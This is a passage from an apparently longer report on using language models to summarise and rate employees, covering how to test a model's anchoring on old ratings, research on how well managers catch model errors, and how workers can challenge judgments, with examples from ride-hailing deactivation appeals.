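1. Take at least 100 real files, remove the names and make two versions of each. The versions differ only in the rating for year 1, which is a 2 in one and a 4 in the other.
2. Have the model propose a current rating from each version several times, always in a new conversation, and average the results.
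3. Give the files to managers who don't know the workers. Assign the versions at random, and never show one manager both versions of a file.
4. For the model and the managers separately, subtract the average rating with the 2 from the average with the 4.
5. Divide the model's difference by the managers' difference.

Suppose the higher old rating raises the model's proposals by 0.45 points and the managers' ratings by 0.30. The old rating then has 1.5 times as much influence on the model's proposals as on the managers' ratings (0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5).

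A model with a ratio of 1 can still give old ratings too much weight, because managers may do the same. Suppose the employer's records show that, among workers with the same later results, those rated 4 in year 1 now perform only 0.10 points better than those rated 2. The managers' difference of 0.30 is then three times what it should be, and a model with a ratio of 1 would have the same error. If the records instead supported a difference of 0.45, a model with that difference would be right and the managers would be giving the old rating too little weight.

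Even if a model and human managers give an old rating the same weight on average, the effect on workers can differ. Some managers will ignore the rating and others will overreact to it, so a worker may get a fairer review by moving to another team. If the whole company uses one model, the old rating will affect the worker's reviews on every team.

### What can go wrong with the test

The managers' readings are the expensive part. Suppose their ratings of the same file have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 100 readings of each version, the difference of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.22, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to almost 6. With 450 readings of each version, which would take 90 managers reading ten files each, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.3. A small employer can't do this alone, but a vendor or a group of employers could. The report should also give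 the two differences, because the ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small.

Running the model repeatedly on the same files is no substitute for using more files. Kapetanovic and colleagues based their margins of error on the number of texts rather than the number of scores, because scoring one text many times gives little information about how the model would treat another. If the effect of the old rating varies between files with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model's figure of 0.45 has a margin of error of about 0.22 with 20 files and 0.10 with 100.

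The model and the managers must also use the same form and instructions, and the employer must analyse their ratings in the same way. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports halo scores of .00 to .26 for human raters when they were analysed alone, and .36 to .59 for the same raters when they were analysed together with models. This difference was enough to reverse the comparison between the people and the models.

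A ratio calculated from average ratings may differ from one calculated from decisions. In the experiment with random earlier scores, DeepSeek-R1's average fell almost four times as far as Gemma's, but Gemma's pass rate fell slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's. If workers need a rating of 4 to get a bonus, the employer should calculate a second ratio from the share of workers who reach 4.

The altered file must also remain believable. A rating of 4 beside "not a team player" may look like an error, and a reader may then rely on the comment instead. The employer can change only the rating in files without such a comment, and change both the rating and the comment in the others.

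Finally, changing one old rating leaves its influence on the later ratings in place. In the illustration where all past ratings count, the first rating has a total weight of 0.37 in year 5. If someone changes only that rating and not those for years 2 to 4, the result moves by just 0.15 for each point, so the test would miss more than half of the effect. To capture all of it, the employer would have to replay the history from year 1, with both the model and the managers rating one year at a time and every new rating added to the file for the next year.

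## Whether a manager's review catches the model's errors

Employers usually answer the objection that a model may misjudge a worker by saying that a manager makes the final decision. JPMorgan holds its staff responsible for the reviews they submit, and Wonder lets managers argue against its system's result. A manager's review protects the worker only if the manager corrects the model's output when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. People fail to correct wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily and discount other information. They also override correct output because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

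### What the manager needs

To correct an error, a manager has to notice it, know something about the worker that doesn't come from the model, have time to check, and be free to disagree. Suppose the summary of the invented worker's file includes the phrase "has struggled with collaboration".

| The manager must | Manager A, who wrote the old reviews | A manager who has just taken over |
|---|---|---|
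| Notice the error | The phrase matches A's own opinion, so nothing looks wrong | The phrase sounds plausible, and there is nothing to compare it with |
| Have independent knowledge | A knows the work, but saw it through the same opinion | The new manager has only the file, or only the summary |
| Have time | A sees no reason to reread reviews A wrote | Several years of reviews on every team member arrive at once |
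| Be free to disagree | A would have to admit an earlier mistake | The new manager would have to contradict a predecessor |

Manager A would spot a wrong date or an invented project that a newcomer would accept. But the experiments on promotion choices suggest that A will tend to defend the judgment itself. A may even take the summary as confirmation from a neutral source, although it is based only on A's own comment.

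The best reviewer is probably manager B after a year or two, because B has seen the work and didn't write the low ratings. B would have been a poor reviewer in the first month of year 4. A policy that "a manager reviews every summary" does not distinguish between the two situations.

### Following biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct racial bias in an AI's recommendations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three men to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated recommendations. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 choices. For high-status jobs, the results were:

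| Recommendations | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| White candidates favoured 74% of the time | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

Participants copied a bias from the AI that they didn't show on their own. Even those who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

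The design made it easy to follow the AI. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group, so a slight hint could decide which one, and no single choice was a mistake. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject plainly bad advice. Some participants were careless, and the researchers excluded 15% of the original choices because they included the unqualified man. But a manager who has to pick one of several similar employees for promotion is in much the same position, because each choice is defensible and the bias shows only across many choices, which no individual manager sees.

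In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

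The professionals favoured women when they decided on their own. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they favoured men when they used the biased one, despite the warning. Yet they followed neither AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A manager can therefore often disagree with a model and still pass on its bias.

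In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Without such feedback, a manager cannot learn which of the model's errors to look for.

### Expertise, time and "I don't know"

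Expertise doesn't stop people from being swayed by advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates with and without AI advice. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure about as much weight as their own independent one, whether the advice made them more accurate or less. The effect was stronger under time pressure. Managers usually write reviews for the whole team within the same few weeks, so time pressure probably strengthens the effect in annual reviews.

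*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Training may explain the difference, but so may the academy's careful selection of cadets.

A manager who has just taken over a team can't answer many questions about a worker, and a model's proposal makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money depended on being right, participants with advice still declined only 7% of the time, though they were readier to override the AI, which improved their accuracy. An employer could at least include "not enough information" as an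 answer on the review form, so that a new manager doesn't have to accept or change the model's number without any basis for either.

### Errors that people do catch

Review works much better when the reviewer can check the answer against something on the same page. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

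If a summary gives manager B's rating as 3 when it was 4, the error is easy to catch. An unfair conclusion such as "has struggled with collaboration" is harder to catch, because manager A's comment seems to support it. Managers who check summaries will therefore probably correct wrong numbers and dates far more often than unfair conclusions.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computed risk score to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. A fault made some of the scores wrong, and Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the staff overrode many of them. Unlike Wilson's participants, these staff could also draw on the report itself and on their experience of similar cases, and some answers were clearly worse than others. Manager B, who works with the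 employee every day, has a similar advantage, but someone who approves ratings for 200 employees in another building does not.

The effects of the reviewer's attitude and rewards are less predictable. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also changed more answers that were right. A bonus had no clear effect, but it was only 75 pence and went to the most accurate tenth of participants, so most may not have expected to win it. Managers have more at stake, but employers seldom pay them for accurate ratings.

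### When managers override good advice

More overrides don't necessarily mean better decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms by the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who overrode a hiring test's recommendations more often made worse hires on average. In the comparison of cadets and the public, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Most of the professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues would also have earned more by always following the AI, though it had an unusual advantage because it had learned from the same pool of applicants.

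The advice in these studies was mostly good, and the hiring test measured applicants directly. When a model also works from measured output, as GPT-5-mini did in the typing study, an employer has reason to be wary when managers override it. But if the model's only evidence is manager A's reviews, managers with fresh knowledge of the work should override it more often.

### The dispute over human oversight

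Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the oversight required. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, so agencies and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review that case. Similarly, an employer could measure how many of a model's errors its managers catch before relying on their reviews. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, also argue that rules requiring a person in the process don't address AI's influence on that person.

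Catching errors is only one argument for human oversight. *Better together*, an article on the European Union's AI Act, links oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing discrimination. An employee can ask manager B why the rating is a 3, and B can take account of a bereavement that nobody recorded. These are good reasons to keep a person in the decision, but they don't make that person a reliable check on bias. Green's criticism is strongest when the manager's signature is an employer's only safeguard.

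Both sides have limited evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Much of the remaining literature is conceptual. No published experiment seems to have tested how managers review a model's account of people on their own teams, and managers know more and have more to defend than online participants do.

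### What managers report

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control workers, and groups the methods under three aims. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can do and recommending what they should do. They evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. A model that proposes a rating evaluates the worker, but it also makes a recommendation to the manager, who is an employee too. If the company then tracks how often each manager departs from the proposed ratings, it is evaluating the manager as well, and the manager's freedom to disagree depends on what the company does with that record.

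In the OECD survey of six countries, 60% of managers said algorithmic management had improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. But nearly two thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), being unable to follow the logic of the tool's output (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or an increase.

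The 60% measures how managers feel about their decisions, and the experiments suggest that people judge their own decisions poorly. Some of Wilson's participants dismissed the recommendations but still followed them. The two largest concerns are more informative because they bear directly on review. A manager who can't follow the logic behind a proposed rating can only compare the rating with their own impression. And if nobody knows who answers for a wrong decision, the manager has less reason to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

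Almost 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one safeguard, most often guidelines. The OECD says researchers still need to find out how well such measures work.

### Five ways to arrange the review

Researchers have tested some common proposals on other tasks, but apparently none of them on managers with work history files.

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| The manager rates before seeing the model's output | Tested on other tasks |
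| Every claim links to a dated source | Tested on factual questions |
| A second reviewer has not seen past ratings | Proposed, with some indirect evidence |
| The employer logs overrides | Proposed, with evidence of a possible side effect |
| Someone audits a sample of decisions | Proposed |

Having managers **rate the employee first**, before they see the model's rating, has the best support. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely on AI less blindly when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) helps explain why. Participants' estimates covered 51% of the distance from a misleading number to the truth when they saw the number before the background information, and 68% when they saw it afterwards.

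The pull was weaker but still there, so the employer should keep the first rating as well as the final one. It can then calculate how much the manager moved:

model's influence = (final rating − first rating) / (model's rating − first rating)

If manager B first gives a 4, the model proposes a 3 and B settles on 3.5, the influence is 0.5. If most managers change their rating to match the model's, their review adds little. Rating first doesn't remove an opinion that manager A already holds, but it prevents A from treating the summary as the source of that opinion.

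*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool built on this principle. Reviewers complete their own evaluation, and the software then shows it next to the AI's, with excerpts from the source for each of the AI's conclusions.

**Links to sources** help only if managers read the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 24 of the 96 people who saw an answer with one citation checked it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and a smaller share of the other systems', but were mostly satisfied with the answers. Sources can do harm when nobody opens them. According to research summarised in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the presence of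 sources makes people more confident in their answers, and checking the sources helps people tell when to rely on the AI.

Printing the relevant passage beside a claim works better than printing the model's explanation of it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of the answer. People given the paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article, with similar accuracy. Those given the explanation were also fast but missed more errors. For complex answers, the full article may still be the safest choice. Explanations can help in other settings: *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision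 Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions.

For the invented worker, the claim "has struggled with collaboration" would appear beside the dated comment it rests on, "not a team player". A reader would see at once how little evidence supports the claim, but would not know whether the comment was fair.

A second reviewer who hasn't seen past ratings can't anchor on them. The case of the newcomers at the financial services firm, whose managers had no earlier ratings to consult, is weak evidence that this could matter. The second reviewer must also know the work. A manager from another department who sees only the results can judge those, but not teamwork.

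It is just as important that the second reviewer doesn't start from the model's summary. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who had worked independently, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The comparison covers only one paper, and the two groups were made up of different people, but it shows how a shared summary could lead two managers to agree without giving the worker an independent second opinion.

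**Logging overrides** would show an employer which managers never disagree with the model, and whether managers override it more for some groups than for others. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides for this reason. But logging can discourage managers from disagreeing if it makes disagreement more work. Participants in a study by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer of an AI's figures when they had to enter the right figure for each one they rejected. Accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but that may not be true of ratings. An employer can avoid the problem by asking for a one-sentence reason whether the manager accepts the proposal or changes it. It should also compare overrides with later results, since the number of overrides alone is ambiguous, as the dwindling exceptions at Wonder show.

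**Audits** suit the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues found, because an auditor can compare many decisions at once. The sample should include proposals that managers accepted, because those contain the errors that review missed. If 5% of summaries contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. But the auditor must also recognise the error, and if auditors succeed only 31% of the time, as Beck's participants did on the hardest kind, the chance of finding any error in 60 summaries falls to about 61%.

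An employer can measure how often its own managers catch errors by planting known ones, as Beck and Irons did. It would give managers practice summaries alongside the files, some with a wrong date and some with an unsupported conclusion, and count how many of each they correct. If they fix nearly all the dates but few of the conclusions, their approval of a real summary means the facts are probably right but is weak evidence that the judgment is fair.

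## What workers need in order to challenge a judgment

The worker is often the person best placed to notice an unfair conclusion about them. The invented worker was there for the disputed project in year 1, while a manager who reads "has struggled with collaboration" five years later can only compare the phrase with manager A's comment. Workers also have a stake in the answer and may remember events in their own favour, so someone has to check their account too. Researchers use "contestability" to mean a worker's practical ability to see a judgment, dispute it with someone who has the power to change it, and have it corrected.

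### The steps of a challenge

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses 65 submissions from companies, universities, public bodies and others on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Together, the submissions describe a process in which a person must learn of the decision and of the right to contest it, receive an explanation, ask for a review and get a new result. None gives details of how a person would ask for the review.

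Workers who want to challenge a judgment drawn from a work history file need a longer list of things, because the error may be in the file, the instructions to the model or the summary.

| What the worker needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| To know that a model was used | The worker takes the phrase for the manager's own view and argues about the wrong thing |
| The file, the summary and the instructions | The worker can't tell whether the phrase rests on one comment or ten |
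| Reasons tied to dated evidence | The worker can only deny having a general trait |
| A chance to add an account | The reviewer knows only manager A's version |
| A reviewer with power to change the result and no stake in it | Manager A reviews manager A's own comment, or a neutral person can only pass the complaint on |
| A deadline, and protection from retaliation | The promotion goes to someone else before the answer comes, or the worker never complains |
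| Correction of every later summary built on the error | Next year's summary repeats the phrase |

A challenge can fail at any of these seven points. If a justified challenge had a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, only about 48% of justified challenges would pass all seven.

Workers need the instructions the manager gave the model, because a model told to "list strengths and weaknesses" will usually supply a weakness even when the file contains little evidence of one. They also need the summary the manager read, since running the model again may produce different wording. A manager who pasted the file into a private chatbot may not have kept the prompt or the reply, so the employer has to require managers to save both.

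Choosing who reviews a judgment is harder. Lyons and colleagues quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who questions whether a company can provide a fair process when its interests differ from those of the people it judges. Many submissions therefore favoured independent review, although the organisation that made a decision is usually in the best position to reverse it. For private companies, the Law Council of Australia proposed an internal process first, then review by an independent regulator. Asking the model to reconsider is a poor substitute for either, because a model that is shown the earlier judgment is less likely to correct it.

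Some researchers want to build the means of challenge into the software instead of adding an appeal afterwards. Lyons and colleagues describe work by Hirsch and others on a system that evaluates psychotherapists' sessions. Hirsch's team proposes testing the model for accuracy, showing its confidence level, letting therapists trace an output to its source, training them to use the system, and monitoring it for wider faults. A therapist could then correct an error or record a disagreement before anyone used the score. This takes less effort than an appeal, but it doesn't help if a supervisor can ignore the disagreement.

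### Experiments on due process in appraisal

In 1992, long before language models, Folger, Konovsky and Cropanzano compared a good appraisal to a fair trial. Grayson's *The relationship between perceptions of due process and satisfaction* lists the criteria of this approach as adequate notice, a fair hearing and judgment based on evidence. For an employee, that means knowing the standards in advance, being able to respond to a proposed assessment, and getting a rating based on what happened. These criteria match most of the table but not its last row. A corrected form stayed corrected in 1992 because no software was writing new summaries from old ones.

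In *Due-Process in Performance-Appraisal*, Taylor and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned pairs of employees and managers to either a due-process appraisal system or their employer's existing one. Employees in the due-process group received lower ratings, but they considered the system fairer and their appraisals more accurate, thought better of their managers, and were more inclined to stay with the organisation.

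Employees in the due-process group received lower ratings, so high ratings can't explain why they considered the system fairer. Managers in that group also said they could resolve work problems better, were more satisfied with their jobs, and distorted ratings less to serve their own interests. Less distortion could explain the lower ratings, since managers who want to avoid trouble usually rate too high, but the managers were reporting on their own honesty.

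The experiment's main gap is that it measured how accurate employees thought their ratings were, but not whether they were right. A good hearing could make people more willing to accept a wrong judgment. An employer that listens politely and changes nothing might gain some of the same goodwill. Employers should therefore track how many judgments their reviewers change, as well as how satisfied employees are.

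*Procedural justice and performance appraisal* (1993), a field experiment, found that adding elements of fair procedure to an appraisal system made employees more satisfied with it, although the data did not fit the theory meant to explain the increase. Mayer and Davis followed an organisation for 14 months and found that employees trusted top management more after it introduced a more acceptable appraisal system. Taylor, Masterson and colleagues found in *Managers' reactions to procedurally just performance management systems* (1998) that managers who felt their own latest evaluation was unfair welcomed a fairer system more than other managers did.

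### Appeals by ride-hailing drivers

Uber and Lyft can deactivate drivers, which blocks their access to the app and ends their income from it. Studies of deactivation show what happens when workers have to find out the reason for a judgment, reach someone with authority and prove an error. These studies concern platform software, not language models that read personnel files.

In 2021, Seattle became the first American city to let drivers challenge the deactivation of their accounts through arbitration, with help from a resolution centre run by a union. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington study, covered about 1,400 of the centre's cases, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of the drivers whom the union helped got their accounts back.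 Drivers who succeeded were suspended for a median of 111 days. Of the drivers surveyed, 87% relied on income from driving for basic needs.

In Chicago, when a company deactivates a driver, the city suspends the licence that the driver needs for every ride-hailing app. NBC Chicago's *'Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* reports that 20,659 drivers lost their licences this way between 2019 and 2024, and that 3.7% got them back. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that the total has since passed 30,000 and that the share reinstated is still below 4%.

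Two drivers' organisations in New York give opposite accounts of appeals against deactivation. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a New York Taxi Workers Alliance survey of nearly 350 deactivated drivers, almost all of whom had tried to appeal. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year.

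| Place | Who counts | Share reinstated |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Drivers whom the union's centre helped | About 80% |
| Chicago | Everyone who lost a licence after deactivation | Under 4% |
| New York, Alliance survey | 154 Uber drivers who appealed | About 5% |
| New York, Guild | All cases the Guild opened | 90% |

Much of the difference comes from who is counted. Suppose companies remove 1,000 drivers, 50 of them get help with an appeal, and 40 of those win. Those 40 are 80% of the drivers who got help but only 4% of those removed. The Chicago figure includes drivers who never appealed and drivers who deserved removal. The Alliance's survey may have attracted drivers who were still locked out, and the Guild may take on cases it expects to win. Lyft objected that the Seattle study left out drivers who used the company's own review process.

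More than half of the Seattle cases also involved minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned document in place of an original. A driver can fix those by supplying a single document, but a worker has no document that would disprove a judgment such as "not a team player". Challenges to an appraisal could therefore succeed much less often, even with equally good representation.

Errors seem common in automated decisions. In a Human Rights Watch (2025) survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, nearly half of those whose accounts were automatically deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch says the results don't generalise. Uber says that people control its review process, and that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025.

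### What secrecy costs

Ceresa Cohran, a Chicago driver with a 4.92-star rating, needed three weeks to find out why Uber had deactivated her. According to NBC Chicago, a passenger had accused her of spitting, which she denies. By then she could no longer prove much about an ordinary day of driving. She switched to Lyft. Two weeks later, Lyft deactivated her, telling her by email that it had no information about the incident. She eventually sued, settled with Uber and got her account back.

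Lyft repeated Uber's decision without having the facts behind it. A personnel file can cause the same problem when a new department acts on an old rating and nobody there knows why it was given. The worker then has to persuade people who can't discuss the reasons for the rating that it was wrong.

Secrecy also changes how people behave while they still have the job. Drivers in the Seattle focus groups described complaints that passengers had invented or made in revenge. Yoon-Hendricks writes that drivers underreported unsafe conditions because they feared deactivation and knew how hard it was to reverse. In an office, employees who don't know how a model will use their words might stop admitting mistakes in self-assessments, or stop reporting problems that could look like conflict. The file would then contain less evidence, and a reader would have to rely more on verdicts.

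Some drivers lose access to their evidence when they lose their account. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) studied the Washington State union that handles their appeals. To claim lost wages, union staff need a driver's earnings for the 12 weeks before deactivation, but a driver who is completely locked out can't open the app to get them. A dismissed employee is in much the same position, because the emails about the year 1 project are in an account the employer has closed.

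Seattle's rules reduced this disadvantage by setting a default payment. If the company neither supplied a wrongly deactivated driver's earnings records nor accepted the driver's own evidence of earnings, it owed the driver a fixed $200 a day, or $22,200 for a suspension of 111 days. So a company had a reason to produce its records when the driver had earned less than that. An employer could adopt a similar default for appraisals, under which a disputed comment doesn't count unless the employer can produce evidence for it.

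Help matters as much as access to records. Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023) reports that 83% of the surveyed drivers did not speak English as a first language. Most (80%) said they could reach a helpful person at the union's centre, but only 23% of those strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust termination with Uber and Lyft. The union is not neutral about its own service. The Seattle study also didn't assign representation at random, and drivers there gained stronger legal rights at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the 80% success rate was due to the union. Few workers can count on help from the press, but ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) reports that several drivers got their accounts back after they asked a television station for help.

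### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

Employers have good reasons to worry about the volume of complaints. Australia's employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, expected its workload for the year to June 2026 to be more than 70% higher than three years earlier. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that its president, Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that the main cause is potential litigants' growing use of AI tools. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) adds that more people now represent themselves, often with advice from AI and little experience of such disputes. Small employers complain that people can cheaply make claims that are expensive to answer, according to Dynamic Business.

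Most of these claims concern the end of a job, though, and correcting a comment earlier takes much less time. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees each disputed something once a year and each dispute took four hours, the total would be 200 hours, about five weeks of one person's time. The tribunal is trying early contact, usually within 14 days and often before the employer has filed a response, and says many cases can finish quickly this way. Software can also save time. Rao and colleagues built a tool that could cut the time the union needed for a lost-wage report from two or three hours to about two minutes.

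Waiting for a tribunal also rarely corrects the record. Employees lodged 4,841 unfair dismissal claims in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*. That quarter, 4,030 cases settled without a decision, and the tribunal found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair. It ordered six employers to take the worker back. Cases that reached a judgment took 110.5 days on average. A settlement may be good for the worker, but the parties can agree on a payment without establishing whether the old reviews were right.

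The conflict with confidentiality is harder to resolve. Colleagues may give honest feedback only if the worker won't learn who said what, and someone who reports harassment may need protection. Uber told Work-Bites that it tries to give drivers enough detail to respond but not enough to identify the rider. In a team of five, even a date may reveal who wrote a comment. The employer can give the worker the substance of the comment and let the reviewer question the person who wrote it in private. If even the substance would reveal who that was, the comment shouldn't lower a rating on its own, because the worker can't answer it. Confidentiality is no reason to withhold manager A's comment, since the worker already knows who the manager was.

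Openness could also help people manipulate the system. A worker who reads the model's instructions may write a self-assessment to suit them, and a chatbot can turn a weak grievance into ten persuasive pages. But keeping the instructions secret gives an advantage only to those who find them out. If praise for AI raises a rating, as the experiment with rewritten résumés suggests it could, the employer needs to fix the model's instructions. A one-page complaint form covering what happened, when, and who else was there removes the advantage of length and helps people who have a good case but write badly.

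Even with a simple form, the worker still has to start the process. People with the least money, time or confidence are the least likely to do so, and several submissions to the Australian consultation warned against relying on people harmed by a decision to challenge it. The Drivers Union wrote in a report on its work in Seattle that "rights alone have little impact" without support. Employers can reduce the burden on workers by auditing undisputed decisions and by correcting every affected file when one complaint reveals a common error.

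### Individual and collective challenges

Some faults are almost impossible to see from one file. Suppose an instruction causes a model to present a single comment as a general weakness in 5% of its summaries. Each affected worker sees one odd sentence. A union that collected 200 summaries would expect to find the fault in about ten, and could ask the employer to change the instruction instead of correcting each summary. Works councils, which are elected to represent a company's employees in Germany and several other countries, could do the same.

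Taken together, the Seattle cases revealed a pattern that no single driver could have noticed. The companies deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. The researchers concluded that the companies had more often removed drivers of colour for problems that were easy to resolve. This inference isn't certain, because the two groups may have sought help for different kinds of cases, but it gave the companies something specific to explain.

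A group can also challenge the lack of an appeals process, which is hard for one person with nowhere to complain. In April 2026, Rideshare Drivers United, which represents roughly 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber, alleging that it had not given California drivers the appeals process it owed them (Wallace, 2026, *USA: Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*). Some of the Australian submissions supported class actions because they cost each person less and because an AI system is likely to affect people as members of a group.

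Collective challenges also have drawbacks. Pooling files means showing reviews and pay records to more people. When Rao and colleagues asked drivers to link their accounts to the union's tool, security warnings from the platforms frightened some of them, and the consent process caused delays. Representatives' interests can also differ from their members'. In New York, the Alliance supported a bill to limit deactivations, while the Guild opposed it as a threat to the appeals process it had developed with Uber.

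Workers need a representative who can find patterns across their files, and each worker also needs a way to correct individual entries. Giving the model better instructions wouldn't remove "not a team player" from one worker's file. In Australia, disputes have been shifting from collective to individual for the past ten years, and the Fair Work Commission says the shift has accelerated in the past three.

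### The invented worker disputes the year 1 comment

Suppose the invented worker applies for promotion in year 6, and a model writes a one-page summary for the panel. It includes the phrase "has struggled with collaboration". The employer tells the worker that a model wrote the summary and provides a copy, along with the file and the instruction, which was to give "three strengths and two concerns from the last five years". The worker can now see that the model had to list two concerns, however good the file was.

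The worker asks what evidence the sentence is based on. The employer finds only manager A's comment from year 1, which gives no example. The worker then writes an account that someone else can check. In March of that year, manager A wanted to deliver a system before the team had finished testing it. The worker objected by email, the delivery slipped by three weeks, and two colleagues saw the whole exchange. The emails are in the company's archive, so the worker asks the reviewer to retrieve them.

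The reviewer runs another department, has never worked for manager A or manager B, and can change the file. The personnel office gives the reviewer the comment, the emails and the worker's account, but withholds the five ratings and the summary because they could sway the reviewer. Manager A can also respond, and says that the objection was fine but that the worker then kept the test results from colleagues for a week. The reviewer asks the two colleagues about this.

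The company takes its timetable from an agreement described in Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. The agreement requires Uber to answer a driver's request for information within two weeks. The two sides then try to settle informally within 30 days of an appeal. If they fail, Uber has to show just cause in a formal process with a third party. At the company, the promotion panel waits for the reviewer's finding.

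| What the reviewer finds | What happens to the comment |
|---|---|
| The emails and colleagues support the worker | The employer removes it from everything that managers and models read |
| They support manager A | The employer replaces it with the event: "In March of year 1, withheld test results from colleagues for a week" |
| Nobody can establish what happened | The employer removes it, because it can't support the comment |

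The third outcome is the most debatable, since manager A may have been right but failed to write down an example. Removing the comment could then hide a real problem. But a serious problem should have appeared again under manager B, who recorded nothing like it in two years. The rule also gives managers a reason to record events as they happen. Even the second outcome helps the worker, because a reader can see that the event happened once, five years ago.

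The worker needs to be able to complain in year 6, because in year 2 manager A was still writing the reviews and a complaint might have led to another low rating. A deadline of, say, 60 days after a comment first appears would have forced the worker to either take that risk or stay silent. The time limit should restart whenever the employer uses the comment for a new decision.

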